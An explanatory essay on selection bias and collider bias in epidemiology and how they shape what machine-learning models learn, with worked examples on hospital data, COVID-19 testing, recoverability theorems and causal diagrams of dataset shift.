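# Selection bias in training data and how it leads AI models to misgeneralize

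## How can choosing examples create a false pattern?

Selection bias occurs when the way data were selected makes a relation in the data differ from the same relation in the population of interest. It matters in machine learning because models learn from examples that somebody has chosen. A company decides which websites to copy, a program removes pages that look like spam, and developers train a model on the answers that paid raters ranked highest. Any of these steps can change how often two features appear together, and a model trained on the result can learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease across populations, have long dealt with this problem because much of their data comes from people who happened to be in hospital or to return a questionnaire.

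Suppose that half of all web pages are well written, half are on a given topic, and the two qualities are independent. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the pages. A filter that keeps every page with at least one of the two qualities discards only the pages that are both badly written and off topic. Among the pages it keeps, half of the well-written ones are on topic, while all of the badly written ones are. The filter's rule looks sensible and it changes no page, but the correlation between good writing and being on topic is 0 across all pages and −0.5 among those it keeps.

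When trained only on pages that passed the filter, a model would get better at identifying on-topic pages by treating bad writing as a sign of relevance. That sign would be useless on the unfiltered web. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because ten times as many pages passed through the same filter would have the same proportions.

### Confounders and colliders

Epidemiologists reason about such cases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that if A had been different, the probability or expected value of B would have been different too. Researchers draw the arrows based on what they believe about the world. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) stresses that data alone cannot prove these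 assumptions, and that a diagram is useful because it lets others see and dispute them.

A confounder, one of the two causal structures that matter most here, is a common cause of two variables. It can make them associated even when neither causes the other. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less periodontitis, a gum disease. The bookshelves have no effect on gums, but richer and better-educated people own more of them and also see the dentist more often. Without those differences in social position, the association would disappear.

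A collider is the reverse, a variable caused by two others. Periodontitis is again an example, because bacteria on the teeth and a faulty immune response both contribute to it. Suppose that these two causes are unrelated in the general population, so that nobody can judge a person's immune response from how clean their teeth are. A dentist who sees a patient with diseased gums but clean teeth can still infer that the immune response is probably at fault. The two causes are therefore associated among patients with the disease.

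Looking only at people who share one value of a variable removes a misleading association if the variable is a confounder, but can create one if it is a collider. Epidemiologists explain this using paths, which are chains of arrows that connect two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means restricting the data to one of its values or adjusting for it in the analysis. Conditioning on a confounder stops the path through it from carrying association, while conditioning on a collider lets association through a path that carried none before.

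Selection can be added to the diagram as a variable, S, which is 1 for examples in the dataset and 0 for those left out. In the case of the web pages, writing quality and topic each send an arrow into S, which makes S a collider. Anyone who works with the kept pages sees only S = 1 and has therefore conditioned on a collider, perhaps without knowing that a filter existed. This opens a path between writing quality and topic, because a kept page that wasn't selected for its writing must have been selected for its topic. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* points out that restricting the data on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. A path can also open between two features that don't influence selection themselves, if each shares a cause with it.

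Some selection bias doesn't involve a collider. If a drug works better in young people and a trial enrols mostly young people, the trial overstates the benefit for the whole population, but its estimate is right for the people enrolled. Collider bias can make the estimate wrong even for the people studied. *Collider Stratification Bias I* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical study of smoking and lung cancer that recruits only people aged 100 or more. Smoking shortens life, so smokers who reach that age are likely to have other advantages, some of which may also protect against cancer. Smoking could then look protective in the sample even though it harms every smoker in it.

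### Hospital patients

The false association that selection can create is usually named after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, though *Taming Entanglement* (2025), a paper on quantum correlations, traces an early version of the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), Berkson examined the practice of looking for links between diseases by counting hospital patients. Each disease has its own chance of leading to admission, so the conditions under study affect who is counted. As a result, two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be associated among hospital patients.

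For three decades this remained an argument from probability. The evidence came when Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, used household interviews to compare the general population with people who had been in hospital. Interviewers had asked random samples of the public about their illnesses and recent hospital stays, so the same records covered 2,784 people and the 257 of them who had been in hospital during the previous six months. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, printed the counts for two pairs of conditions. Those counts give the admission rates and odds ratios below. An odds ratio compares the odds of one condition among people with and without the other; a value of 1 means no association.

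| | Respiratory disease, and disease of the bones and organs of movement | Allergic or metabolic disease, and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, of those with both | 5 of 17 (29%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Admitted, of those with the first only | 15 of 207 (7%) | 21 of 136 (15%) |
| Admitted, of those with the second only | 18 of 184 (10%) | 27 of 127 (21%) |
| Admitted, of those with neither | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) |
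| Odds ratio, general population | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Odds ratio, hospitalised people | 4.06 | 0.37 |

Respiratory disease and bone disease were almost unrelated in the general population. They looked strongly linked among hospitalised people because those with both diseases went into hospital about three times as often as anyone else. An association involving fatigue changed from positive in the general population to negative among hospitalised people. The sizes of these associations are unreliable because the estimate of 4.06 for respiratory and bone disease depends on five patients, and the estimate of 0.37 for fatigue depends on one. One more admission would have roughly doubled the fatigue estimate. The counts do show that selection can distort an association in either direction.

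The direction of the false association depends on how the two causes combine to affect selection. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two causes that are independent in the population. If their effects on the chance of selection multiply, the selected data show no new association. A joint effect larger than that produces a positive association, and a smaller one produces a negative association. For example, a gentler filter on the web pages might keep all pages that are both on topic and well written, half of those with only one of these qualities, and a quarter of those with neither. Two-thirds of the kept pages would then be on topic among both the well-written and the badly written ones, so the filter would create no association. A collider in the diagram therefore shows that an association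 may appear, but the actual selection rates are needed to tell whether one does.

### Samples of the tested and the sick

The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem urgent because nearly all the early data came from people who had volunteered for a study, obtained a test or entered a hospital. Griffith and colleagues work through a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which tests went only to front-line health workers and to members of the public ill enough to need hospital care. Suppose health workers actually get more severe disease because they are more exposed to the virus. The tested sample includes health workers with both mild and severe symptoms but only severe cases from everyone else, so working in health care appears to protect against severe COVID-19. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early studies that relied on testing data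 did show this pattern.

Griffith and colleagues studied UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers, when 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test records. Of the 2,556 characteristics they examined, 811 were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medication, air pollution, blood pressure and genetic ancestry. Any of these could appear to be a risk factor among tested people solely because of who was tested. The finding does not show how many published results were wrong.

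The best-known suspected case involves smoking and COVID-19. Some early reports found fewer smokers than expected among people with the disease, as if smoking protected against infection. Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect and tried a range of selection rates roughly like those of one such report; 40 per cent of the combinations produced at least a twofold association, in one direction or the other. This proves that selection could have produced the pattern, but not that it did. Caspersen, Hernáez and colleagues (2026), in *Cigarette smoking and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, studied 75,735 Norwegian parents, partly using genetic variants linked to smoking, and found no robust evidence that smoking causally affects infection in either direction. They name leftover confounding and collider bias as possible reasons for the earlier results.

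Measuring the bias directly requires data on the people a patient study leaves out. In *Investigation of potential collider bias*, Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used Danish registers covering 3.7 million residents. In the whole population, a fixed increase in fine-particle air pollution was associated with a 23 per cent higher rate of death from COVID-19. The same increase was associated with an 8 per cent higher rate among infected people and a 4 per cent higher rate among hospital patients. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to collider bias, but some of it may arise because pollution also makes infection more likely, a harm that a study of only infected people leaves out.

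Griffith and colleagues note that a model trained on a selected sample can still predict well for people selected in the same way. A model that predicts positive tests from data on tested Londoners should do well among tested people in the north-east of England, provided that the same sorts of people get tests there. The artificial associations created by selection also hold in that group, so using them improves the model's predictions. The model does worse when someone applies it to the general public.

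### From the data to the model

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution by using a feature other than the intended one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. It learned to use position because the stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left. Position was a proxy feature, meaning that it accompanied the intended feature, shape, in training but might not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the exact condition that, even when the intended feature is known, the spurious one provides information about the answer during training but none in use.

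Goal misgeneralization is the corresponding failure in systems that act. A trained agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct. Experimenters had chosen where to put the stars and the coin, so a misleading association need not come from a collider.

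Discussions of these failures often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the data contain a false association, that the model uses it, and that the model treats it as causal.

We can tell whether the data contain a false association by comparing them with the population, without involving a model. Such an association can still be true within the data, as bad writing really is a sign of relevance among the kept pages. Fields also differ in what they call spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, such as the one between the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. A model could still predict one from the other as long as both kept following the moon. For prediction, an association becomes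 a problem when it fails to hold where the model will be used.

Showing that a model uses the association requires testing it on cases that break the pattern. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained only on positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. The model learned to predict a positive verdict when a review mentioned ambiance, and the researchers held out 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern to test for this. That filter left no exceptions in the training data, but when an association is weaker, its strength alone does not determine how much a model will rely on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), image classifiers had to recognise birds, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted the answer while keeping the bird itself 99 per cent predictive. The classifiers relied on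 the background far more than an ideal statistical rule would have. The paper attributes this to backgrounds being more "available", meaning easier for the network to pick up.

A model can also mistakenly treat an association as causal. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, yellow fingertips may help predict gum disease because smoking both stains fingers and damages gums. A model can correctly use the stains as a predictor, but it would be wrong to predict that scrubbing the fingers would prevent gum disease. Language models can make similar errors. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models on statements about the order of events, and the models then inferred more often than chance that the earlier event had caused the later one.

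Some researchers already apply the epidemiologists' diagrams to language models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) draws the prompt as a collider and attributes false links between the events a question mentions and its answer to selection in data collection. That diagram is an assumption about how text is produced, and it needs separate evidence. It is still unclear whether the theory of selection bias predicts when a trained model will rely on a proxy feature, hold a false causal belief or pursue the wrong goal. The theory is precise about data, and includes a theorem on when a population relation is recoverable, meaning it can be computed from the selected data given the causal diagram. But the theory was made for analysts who choose which relation to estimate. In neural network training, several rules may fit the data equally well, and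 nobody chooses which one the network learns.

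## When does selection distort what a model learns, and by how much?

The goal of most supervised learning is to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given the inputs X. In a spam detector, X is the text of an email and Y is whether the email is spam. Developers train the detector on selected emails, so their data show only P(Y|X, S=1), where S=1 means that the email entered the dataset. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the conditions under which P(Y|X) can be computed from P(Y|X, S=1).

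### When the selected data are enough

They prove that P(Y|X) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if S is independent of Y given X in the causal diagram. This means that once we know an example's inputs, its label must not help us guess whether it entered the dataset.

The "if" half follows from the definition of independence. If S is independent of Y given X, then P(Y|X, S=1) equals P(Y|X), so the selected data have the right relation between X and Y. A filter that discards most long emails makes them rarer in the dataset but doesn't change the share of spam among emails with a given text.

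The "only if" half is harder to prove because it rules out every possible method. Bareinboim and colleagues proved it by constructing pairs of populations that produce the same dataset. In their simplest case, only the label affects selection. Suppose that X and Y are independent, that half of the population has Y = 1, and that the dataset includes 90 per cent of those examples but only 30 per cent of the others. Three-quarters of the selected examples then have Y = 1, whatever X is. A population in which three-quarters of all examples have Y = 1 and selection ignores the label would produce the same dataset. The true probability is one-half in the first population and three-quarters in the second, and no algorithm could determine which population the examples came from, however much data it had. The full proof gives such a pair for every diagram in which S and Y stay connected after conditioning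 on X.

The condition can fail even when selection doesn't depend directly on the inputs or the label. Suppose a developer trains a model to guess from a comment's length whether it is abusive, and collects the comments from a few websites. Some websites encourage long comments, and angry people write comments that are both longer and more abusive. Length is therefore a collider, because the website and the author's anger both affect it. On a site that encourages length, the author of a long comment is less likely to be angry, so long comments there are less often abusive than long comments elsewhere. A model trained on comments from those sites would learn the wrong rate of abuse among long comments for the web as a whole. Giving the model the website as an additional input would close the path between selection and abuse.

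### Adding data from outside

When the selected data are not enough, some information about the whole population may fill the gap. Bareinboim and colleagues look for an additional set of variables, C, that makes S independent of Y once both X and C are known. If the selected data include X, Y and C, and an outside source shows how common each value of C is for each X in the population, then

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c, S=1) P(c|x)

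The sum runs over the possible values of C. For each value, the selected data give the correct probability of the label, and the outside data give the correct weight for that probability in the average.

Suppose a model predicts whether a review is positive from whether it mentions the price. Half of the reviews that mention the price are long, and 80 per cent of the long ones and 40 per cent of the short ones are positive, so 60 per cent are positive overall. If a filter keeps 90 per cent of long reviews and 30 per cent of short ones, three-quarters of the remaining reviews that mention the price are long, and 70 per cent are positive. With review length as C, the developer can recover the original 60 per cent by taking the 80 and 40 per cent from the kept reviews and the even split of lengths from an unfiltered sample. The unfiltered sample needs no labels, which are often the expensive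 part.

Other outside facts can also work. In the two-population example, knowing what share of the whole population has Y = 1 would be enough. Selection that depends only on the label leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, and Bayes' rule combines P(X|Y) with the true share to give P(Y|X).

### The size of the distortion

The theorem shows whether selection can distort a relation, but not by how much. For two yes-or-no traits, A and B, the size of the distortion is simple to calculate. Let p11 be the share of the population with both traits, p10 the share with only A, p01 the share with only B, and p00 the share with neither. Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the chances that an example from each group enters the dataset. Each group's share of the dataset is its p times its s, divided by the share of the whole population that enters the dataset.

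The odds ratio in the population is (p11·p00)/(p10·p01). Replacing each p with the corresponding share of the selected data puts the overall share twice above the line and twice below it, so it cancels. This leaves

odds ratio in the selected data = odds ratio in the population × (s11·s00)/(s10·s01)

In the hospital survey, the admission rates for respiratory and bone disease give a factor of about 3.8, which explains the strong link between the two diseases among hospitalised people.

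Consider two filters applied to 400 examples in which A and B are independent and evenly split, so that each combination has 100 examples.

| | First filter keeps | Second filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 90 | 90 |
| A only | 60 | 60 |
| B only | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | 40 |
| Share with B, among kept examples with A | 60% | 60% |
| Share with B, among kept examples without A | 86% | 60% |
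| Odds ratio among kept examples | 0.25 | 1 |

Both filters favour examples with either trait, and both have the same causal diagram, with arrows from A and B into S. The first creates a strong negative association between A and B because it multiplies their odds ratio by (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.25. The second creates no association because it multiplies the odds ratio by (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.6 × 0.6) = 1. This factor is 1 whenever the two traits' effects on the probability of selection multiply.

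Even then, *Causal Inference* (2024), an epidemiology textbook, explains that conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two independent causes, always makes the causes associated for at least one value of that effect. Its example uses a gene that raises the risk of a heart attack and an operation that removes a tumour. If the two affect survival through separate mechanisms, they remain independent among survivors but become associated among the dead. Similarly, the second filter rejects 10, 40, 40 and 60 examples from the four groups, which gives an odds ratio of 0.375. A developer who checked only the rejected examples would find an association that the training data lack.

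The same arrows could represent a filter that creates a positive association. If the filter keeps examples with both traits at a rate of 0.9, those with one at 0.3 and those with neither at 0.2, the odds ratio is 2. *Causal Inference* notes that a standard diagram looks the same whether either cause is enough to produce the effect or both are necessary.

Selection can also hide a real association. If A and B had an odds ratio of 4 in the population, the first filter would reduce it to 1. Researchers sometimes remove an association deliberately by matching, which means choosing cases so that a trait is equally common in the groups they compare. Someone who had only the matched data might wrongly conclude that the traits were unrelated in the population.

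Selection can preserve the odds ratio and still distort probabilities. The second filter raises the share of examples with B from 50 to 60 per cent, so a model trained to predict B from A would overestimate the probability of B. Selection that depends only on the label always preserves the odds ratio but changes P(Y|X). When B is the label, such selection makes s11 equal to s01 and s10 equal to s00, so the factor is 1. Epidemiologists rely on the preserved odds ratio in case-control studies, which deliberately include far more sick people than a random sample would. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the exact condition for recovering an odds ratio from selected data in more complicated diagrams.

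The result carries over to logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature to estimate the log odds of a label. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* proves that selection shifts a feature's weight by the logarithm of the factor above. If a developer selects emails based only on their label, so that the model trains on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, it learns the right weights but the wrong overall rate of spam. In linear regression, the shift is that logarithm multiplied by the variance in the outcome that the features don't explain, so the same selection shifts the weights more when the outcome is noisier.

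### When the selection rates are unknown

The formula requires the selection rates, which researchers often don't have. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) instead gives a limit on how far selection can inflate a risk ratio, which is the risk of an outcome among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The method assumes that selection is independent of the outcome once the exposure and an unmeasured factor, U, are known. The analyst supplies two numbers for the exposed people. The first, r, is the risk of the outcome at the riskiest value of U divided by the risk at the safest. The second, q, is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among selected people than among excluded people. These combine as r·q/(r + q − 1). The analyst does the same for unexposed people, except that q now compares the excluded with the selected. The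 product of the two results is the limit.

Smith and VanderWeele applied the bound to a Brazilian study of Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, a condition in which babies have unusually small heads. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 but left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or elective abortion. Access to medical care might have affected both whether a pregnancy ended in one of these ways and the risk of microcephaly. Using an r of 2 in both groups, and a q of 1.7 for infected women and 1.5 for the others, Smith and VanderWeele calculated a limit of 1.51. Dividing the odds ratio by this limit reduces it only to 48.4. For selection to explain the whole association, all four values would have to be about 16.6, or some even larger, and epidemiologists rarely see effects of that size.

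Selection bias can more easily account for smaller effects. In *Collider stratification bias II*, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) calculated the limit for 256 combinations of the four numbers. It is 3.2 when all four are 3, and 5.2 when all four are 4. If U is unrelated to selection or to the outcome, the limit is 1 and there is no bias. They also report that the bias is typically below 5 per cent when selection depends on neither the exposure nor the outcome but shares a separate cause with each. Interactions and widespread shared causes can raise it to between 10 and 25 per cent.

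These bounds suit a single known gap in the data, such as the missing pregnancies. *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for calculating them, warns that their inputs are hard to specify when many variables affect selection. For a web corpus that has gone through several filters, a bound would be based on guesses about dozens of unmeasured factors and would have little value.

### Three routes into a model

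Training data can mislead a model in three ways: label-dependent selection, input-only selection and a shared source. They need separate treatment because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Selection is label-dependent when the chance of keeping an example depends on its label, even among examples with the same inputs. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease from X-rays but includes only patients who had a biopsy. Doctors ordered biopsies partly because of symptoms that the X-rays don't show, so a sick patient was more likely to enter the dataset than a healthy patient with the same X-ray. This violates the theorem's condition, so the model learns to overestimate the probability of disease. A larger network or more patients from the same hospital would only help the model learn this inflated probability more precisely.

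Input-only selection meets the theorem's condition and so leaves P(Y|X) intact, but it can still mislead a learner by removing the cases that would tell two features apart. A dataset shows P(Y|X) only for inputs that had some chance of entering it. None of the images used to train the network on stars and moons showed a star where the moons appeared. Every label was correct, but a rule based on shape and a rule based on position fitted the images equally well. The theorem doesn't predict which rule a network will learn, since both agree with P(Y|X) on the inputs the dataset covers. Giving extra weight to rare examples can't help here, because the dataset has no examples that separate the two rules.

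A model that is too simple to represent the true relation can go wrong even if no kind of case is missing. Suppose a page is relevant only if it has both trait A and trait B, and that all four combinations are equally common. A simple model gives each trait a fixed number of points and adds them to a constant. Fitted by least squares, the usual measure of fit, it gives each trait 0.5. Now suppose a filter discards nine-tenths of the pages that have B but not A. The filter doesn't change any page's relevance, but the best weights become 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B. B is now nearly sufficient for a high score because pages with B alone, which this scores wrongly, have become rare. A model that could represent "both A and B" would fit all the pages perfectly before and after filtering. Large neural networks can represent very complicated rules, so missing cases are usually the greater concern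 for them.

What counts as the input also affects whether selection is label-dependent. The restaurant-review experiment kept positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not. If the only input is whether a review mentions ambiance, this selection depends on the label and creates a perfect false association. But a language model's input is the whole review, and the text usually settles whether the verdict is positive. Selecting on the verdict then amounts to selecting on the text, and each kept review still has the right label. The model goes wrong in this case because its training data contains no positive reviews that omit ambiance and no negative reviews that mention it.

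A shared source can mislead a model even if nobody discards any data. If a company commissions medical answers from a single team that checks its facts carefully and uses British spelling, every answer will have both the accuracy the company wanted and a spelling habit it didn't ask for. The team is a confounder of the two traits. The traits aren't correlated within the dataset, since neither varies, but they become correlated when the model also learns from other text that is less accurate and mostly uses American spelling. The odds-ratio formula doesn't apply directly because the team never wrote accurate answers with American spelling, so there were none to keep or discard. To get such answers, the company would have to commission them from elsewhere.

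Confounding by a shared source is selection bias only in a loose sense. *Causal Inference* points out that statisticians and econometricians often use "selection bias" for confounding too, because something has selected which people receive a treatment, while epidemiologists tend to reserve the term for bias from how people enter the analysis.

### From predictions to effects

The recoverability theorem above concerns prediction, but finding out what would happen if we changed X requires estimating a causal effect. Epidemiologists have disagreed about which errors in these estimates count as selection bias. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traced many named biases to conditioning on a collider, here a variable affected by both the exposure (or one of its causes) and the outcome (or one of its causes).

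In *Selection Bias Without Colliders*, Hernán (2017) qualified that account, which he had helped to write. Selecting on something that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the exposure can also cause bias, as in the drug trial that enrols too many young people. This happens if the exposure has an effect and the selected factor changes the outcome by a different amount in exposed people than in others. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 80 per cent in young people but only from 40 to 50 per cent in old people, the average gain is 25 percentage points in a population split evenly by age, but 34 points in a randomised trial where 80 per cent of the participants are young. If the drug did nothing for anyone, the trial would correctly show no effect.

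The theorem covers this case because its condition isn't limited to colliders. Age connects selection to recovery, so the trial data alone are not enough. The outside-data formula, with age as C, gives the correct 25 points. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call the error selection bias or a failure to generalise. *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature* (Lu, Howe and colleagues, 2025) describes selection bias as a continually evolving concept.

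*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) gives a rule for each of the two kinds of error. Both rules use a diagram of a hypothetical world in which everybody receives the same treatment. The first rule, for a fair comparison within the sample, applies to people who would be in the sample under that treatment. It requires the outcome they would have to be independent of the treatment they actually received. The second rule, for generalisation, requires the outcome people would have to be independent of whether they would be in the sample. Analysts can apply either rule after adjusting for variables that the treatment doesn't affect. If both rules hold, the result from the sample is right for the whole population.

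The distinction matters most when the treatment changes who is in the sample. Mathur and Shpitser imagine a company that offers flexible working to reduce sick days and studies only its current employees. The programme might also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay. Comparing current employees with and without the programme can show how sick days per employee would differ if the company offered it to everyone rather than to no one. But some of that difference comes from a change in who works there. To estimate the programme's effect on a fixed group of people, the company would have to adjust for chronic illness.

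Mathur and Shpitser also criticise an earlier rule based on colliders and "backdoor" paths, which enter the treatment through an arrow pointing at it. The effect is not recoverable when the treatment affects the outcome and only the outcome affects selection, yet the rule appears to allow this design because its usual diagram contains neither a collider nor a backdoor path. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that the collider is easy to miss because diagrams usually leave out the unmeasured causes of the outcome. The outcome is a collider between the treatment and all of these causes, and selecting on the outcome means conditioning on a consequence of that collider.

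An analysis that passes the newer rules is guaranteed to be unbiased, but when one fails, outside data can sometimes still recover the effect. *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias* (Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes two such situations. One is a simulated trial of a malaria drug that has no effect on malaria. The drug and the disease both cause fever, and people with fever are much more likely to take the blood test that detects malaria. The simulation's settings imply that 40 per cent of each group has malaria, but that among those tested, 57 per cent of the treated and 68 per cent of the untreated test positive, so the drug looks protective. Zhang and Lu ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of three sample sizes. With 100 people, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were usually wide enough to include the true answer of no effect. As the sample grew to 10,000,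 the share that included it fell to zero, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

The researchers recovered the right answer by using fever records for everyone in the trial, including people who never took the test. The earlier rules exclude this correction because the drug affects fever, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment is often a mistake. The correction works here because the analyst averages over the actual rate of fever in each group. The calculation has the same form as the outside-data formula, with fever as C. In the other situation, people in a vaccine trial are asked about headaches, and infection affects both whether they have headaches and whether they respond.

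### Where the diagram comes from

All of these tests of recoverability require someone to supply a causal diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues admit that this is demanding, but argue that any procedure for recovering a relation relies on such knowledge, whether or not its users state it. For instance, their two populations produce identical datasets, so only knowledge of how selection worked could tell the populations apart.

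The selected data also don't show why two variables are associated. *Causal Inference* explains that when two variables are strongly associated, either may cause the other, they may share an unmeasured cause, or the data may have been selected on a common effect. Several of these can be true at once. Patterns among three or more variables sometimes rule out particular causal diagrams, but only if no two influences cancel each other, and matching produces such a cancellation.

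AI developers have one advantage over epidemiologists, because they often write the filter themselves. They can read its code to see which features it uses, and run it on a labelled sample of unfiltered examples to estimate the four keep rates. These checks cover only the stages they control. The code doesn't show why people wrote some pages and not others, or which pages the crawler, the program that collects them, missed. The code is also less informative when a trained model or human raters do the filtering, because either may respond to features that nobody thought to put in the diagram.

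## What do causal diagrams of dataset shift show?

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model is used on. Selection can cause it, but so can changes in the world after training, or using the model in a place where things work differently. Causal diagrams show where the difference arises, and therefore which probabilities should stay the same.

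In the opening chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009), Amos Storkey classifies differences between training and test data by the process that produces them. Some shifts change only how common a cause is, while others, including selection on a common effect, change several distributions at once.

### Three kinds of shift

As before, X stands for the inputs and Y for the label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a marker, D, to the causal diagram. D is 0 in the training setting and 1 where the model is used. An arrow from D to a variable means the process producing that variable may differ between the two settings.

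In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. The diagram is D → X → Y. For example, a model that predicts delivery times from distance might be used on longer journeys than those in its training data, while a journey of any given length still takes as long as before.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, and the diagram is D → Y → X. For example, when a model diagnoses flu from symptoms, fewer of its patients have flu in summer, but those who do still cough as often.

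In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. The usual diagram has arrows from both X and D into Y. For example, if a website tightens its rules on abuse, moderators will label some comments differently than they would have before.

These definitions can overlap. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) defines concept shift as any change in P(Y|X). Label shift usually meets that definition too, because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) depends on how common each label is. So a developer who finds that P(Y|X) differs between two hospitals can't tell from this alone whether the hospitals define a disease differently or one of them has more of it. The diagrams distinguish these two cases, which have different remedies.

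### Causal and anticausal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction causal when a model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because the model predicts which digit a person intended to write from the image that intention produced.

Causal diagrams of dataset shift rely on the assumption that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common each cause is, so there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change when a cause becomes rarer. In causal prediction, where the input X causes the label Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). This should stay the same when the labels become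 more or less common, but P(Y|X) won't.

Castro and colleagues use photographs of skin lesions to show that the causal direction between image and label depends on where the labels came from. They suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Predicting a biopsy result is anticausal, because the disease causes the lesion's appearance and editing the photograph wouldn't change the result. If the label is instead a diagnosis that a dermatologist made by looking at the photograph, predicting it is causal, because editing the photograph could have changed the diagnosis.

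Suppose that 80 per cent of melanomas and 10 per cent of harmless lesions have an irregular border. In a specialist clinic where half of all lesions are melanomas, 89 per cent of the irregular ones are melanomas. In a screening programme where only 5 per cent of lesions are melanomas, 30 per cent of the irregular ones are. Melanomas look the same in both places, but a model trained on the clinic's biopsies would greatly overestimate the risk in screening. Its developers could correct its estimates with Bayes' rule if they knew the rate of melanoma in screening.

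Now suppose the label is the dermatologist's verdict, and the dermatologist calls 90 per cent of irregular lesions and 5 per cent of regular ones suspicious. Irregular lesions make up 45 per cent of lesions in the clinic and 13.5 per cent in screening, but the verdict rates are the same in both places. A model that had learned these rates would need no correction. This holds only if the dermatologist applies the same standard in both places. A dermatologist who knows that melanoma is rare in screening may be less willing to call a lesion suspicious there, which would be concept shift.

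The causal direction also affects what a developer can conclude from unlabelled data. If irregular borders are rarer in a new clinic, a model that predicts verdicts can still be used there. For a model that predicts biopsy results, the same change could mean either that melanoma is rarer or that melanomas look different in the new photographs, and these two cases need different corrections. Schölkopf and colleagues describe ways to tell such cases apart, but these methods require further assumptions, for example about the shape of the noise.

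Their evidence for the independence assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, which improves the estimate of P(X) by adding unlabelled inputs to a labelled dataset. In causal prediction, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y|X), so the extra inputs shouldn't help, but they might in anticausal prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted 31 regression datasets from an earlier study by causal direction. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) but did not significantly reduce it across the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). This fits the theory, although the samples are small and the researchers judged the direction of each dataset themselves.

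### Moving a result to another population

The same reasoning applies to experiments. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when researchers can use the results of an experiment in one population to calculate a causal effect in another population that they can only observe. They call this transportability.

In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

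P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_a P(y|do(x), a) P\*(a)

Here do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, a is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula takes the effect at each age from the trial and weights it by the share of New York's population at that age. The outside-data formula made a similar correction to the drug trial that enrolled too many young people.

Suppose instead that the researchers didn't record age, but found that language skills differ between the cities. Language skills don't affect recovery but vary with age. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same ages as Angelenos and merely learn languages earlier, but not if the difference in skills reflects a difference in age. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

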